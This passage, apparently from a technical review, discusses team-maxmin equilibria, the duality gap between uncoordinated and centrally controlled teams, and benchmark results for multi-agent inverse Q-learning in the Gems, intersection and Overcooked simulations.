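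so 3√(V/a) ≤ 1 and V is at most a/9. The attackers reach this limit by each going to A one time in three.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced this idea for teams that face a single opponent. According to *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019), its main result is that the opponent always has a reply that makes the team's best separate strategies part of a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the defender does so by guarding A two thirds of the time. No Nash equilibrium can give the team more, because the opponent's best reply always holds the team to at most what it could have guaranteed. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) proves that such an equilibrium also exists in some games with infinitely many strategies.

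An analyst could use the team-maxmin equilibrium as a selection rule. A later paper, *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, recommends it for security problems partly because it is unique except in degenerate cases. The rule would exclude the equilibria worth nothing and make the likelihood of the observed play well defined. But it assumes that attackers who can't coordinate their choices have found the best of their equilibria. If the observed team is stuck at A, an analyst using the rule can explain its behaviour only by supposing that at least one of the sites is worth nothing.

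The rule is also harder to apply than the minimax conditions. For known strategies, the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are linear in the payoffs, even with several players. Requiring the observed strategies to be the team's best adds a comparison with every other separate strategy, and these comparisons are not linear. Solving the game for a candidate payoff is also harder. A two-player zero-sum matrix game needs only a linear program, but Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, report that finding an exact equilibrium of a team against one adversary is CLS-complete, which means no efficient method is known.

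### One controller for each team

If a single controller moves both attackers, the controller and the defender play a two-player zero-sum game. The controller has four actions, one for each way of assigning the two attackers to sites. With a/b = 4, the controller should send both attackers to A one time in five and to B otherwise, for an average payoff of a/5. The equilibria in which the attackers get nothing disappear, because the controller can move both attackers to the unguarded site at once. The game again has a single value, and its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

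Without a controller or a signal, von Neumann's equality fails. If the attackers commit to their probabilities first, they get at most a/9. If the defender commits first, the attackers can both go to whichever site is better, and the defender can't hold them below a/5.

Schulman and Vazirani calculate that this gap is at most 2(1 − 2^{1−k}) between two teams of k players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. This maximum is 1 for teams of two and approaches 2, the whole range of payoffs, as the teams grow. They construct a game that reaches it, in which a team whose members all choose the same action beats a team whose members don't, and two unanimous teams play matching pennies. In this game, a team of two whose members randomise separately loses at least 1/2 on average if it commits first, while a team with a shared secret coin can always guarantee 0.

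The two-player model therefore requires the team to have a source of randomness that its members share and its opponents can't see. For a single round, the attackers could agree in advance on a secret list of random choices. In a Markov game, the controller also sees everything that any member sees and can respond immediately, so the real players must either observe the same things or instantly share what they observe. Wang and Klabjan make this assumption in their two-against-two chasing game. It is reasonable for a program that controls several pieces, but human teammates may miss signals or disagree about them. If the attackers choose separately, an analyst who assumes a controller and looks only at each attacker's totals infers a ratio of 2 instead of 4.

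### Evidence from tasks that mix cooperation and competition

In many tasks, the same players help each other at some moments and compete at others. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tests reward inference in three simulations, two of which mix cooperation and competition in this way. In Gems, two players on a grid collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each. Purple gems are worth 6 points, but only if both players stand on purple gems at once. In the second simulation, four cars meet at a road intersection, and each gets a reward of 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 in a collision. The third, Overcooked, is purely cooperative, and both cooks get a reward of 10 whenever either delivers a soup.

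The MAMQL method learns how much each of a player's actions is worth, averaged over what the other players are likely to do, and assumes that the player chooses by the logit rule. It then looks for a reward that explains these averages. The table shows how many points the learned policies earned under the true rewards. The other methods are a multi-agent version of IQ-Learn, which also infers rewards from the learned values of actions, the older MA-AIRL, and behavioural cloning.

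| Policy | Gems, per player | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Multi-agent IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts at the intersection and earned about 90 per cent of their score in Gems, but only 54 per cent in Overcooked. In Gems, the IQ-Learn players went only for purple gems, while the MAMQL players also picked up their own gems on the way. Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL's inferred rewards had a mean squared error 3 to 300 times lower than those of the comparison methods.

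These errors are low even though the method's conditions don't determine most of the reward. Each of the four cars has three actions, so every state has 81 combinations of actions, but the conditions fix only three averages per car. In Gems, suppose a player's partner steps onto a purple gem nine times out of ten. A reward of 6 for stepping onto purple gems together then has the same average as a reward of 5.4 for stepping onto one regardless of what the partner does. The second reward would mislead a player whose new partner ignored purple gems. The reported results don't include a change of partner, so we can't tell from them which kind of reward the method learned.

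Haynam and colleagues mention that the demonstrations may contain different equilibria, and they take their results as a sign that the method is robust. But each task's demonstrations came from one set of simulated experts, and the experiment didn't vary which equilibrium they played. None of the three tasks involves competing teams.

Fitting the logit rule to a cooperative task may still require a choice among equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi propose entropy-regularised Markov games as a setting with a unique equilibrium, and Barbara and colleagues cite such games as an example of a structure that enforces uniqueness. But players with common interests can have several logit equilibria when the noise is low, as in the coordination game.

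When players help each other, an analyst may also want to know whose payoff they care about. A player who crosses the grid in Gems to reach a purple gem may want the 6 points or want the partner to have them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer these two motives separately. They report that they can then train players with any desired level of altruism, even when the demonstrations cover only a limited range of behaviour.
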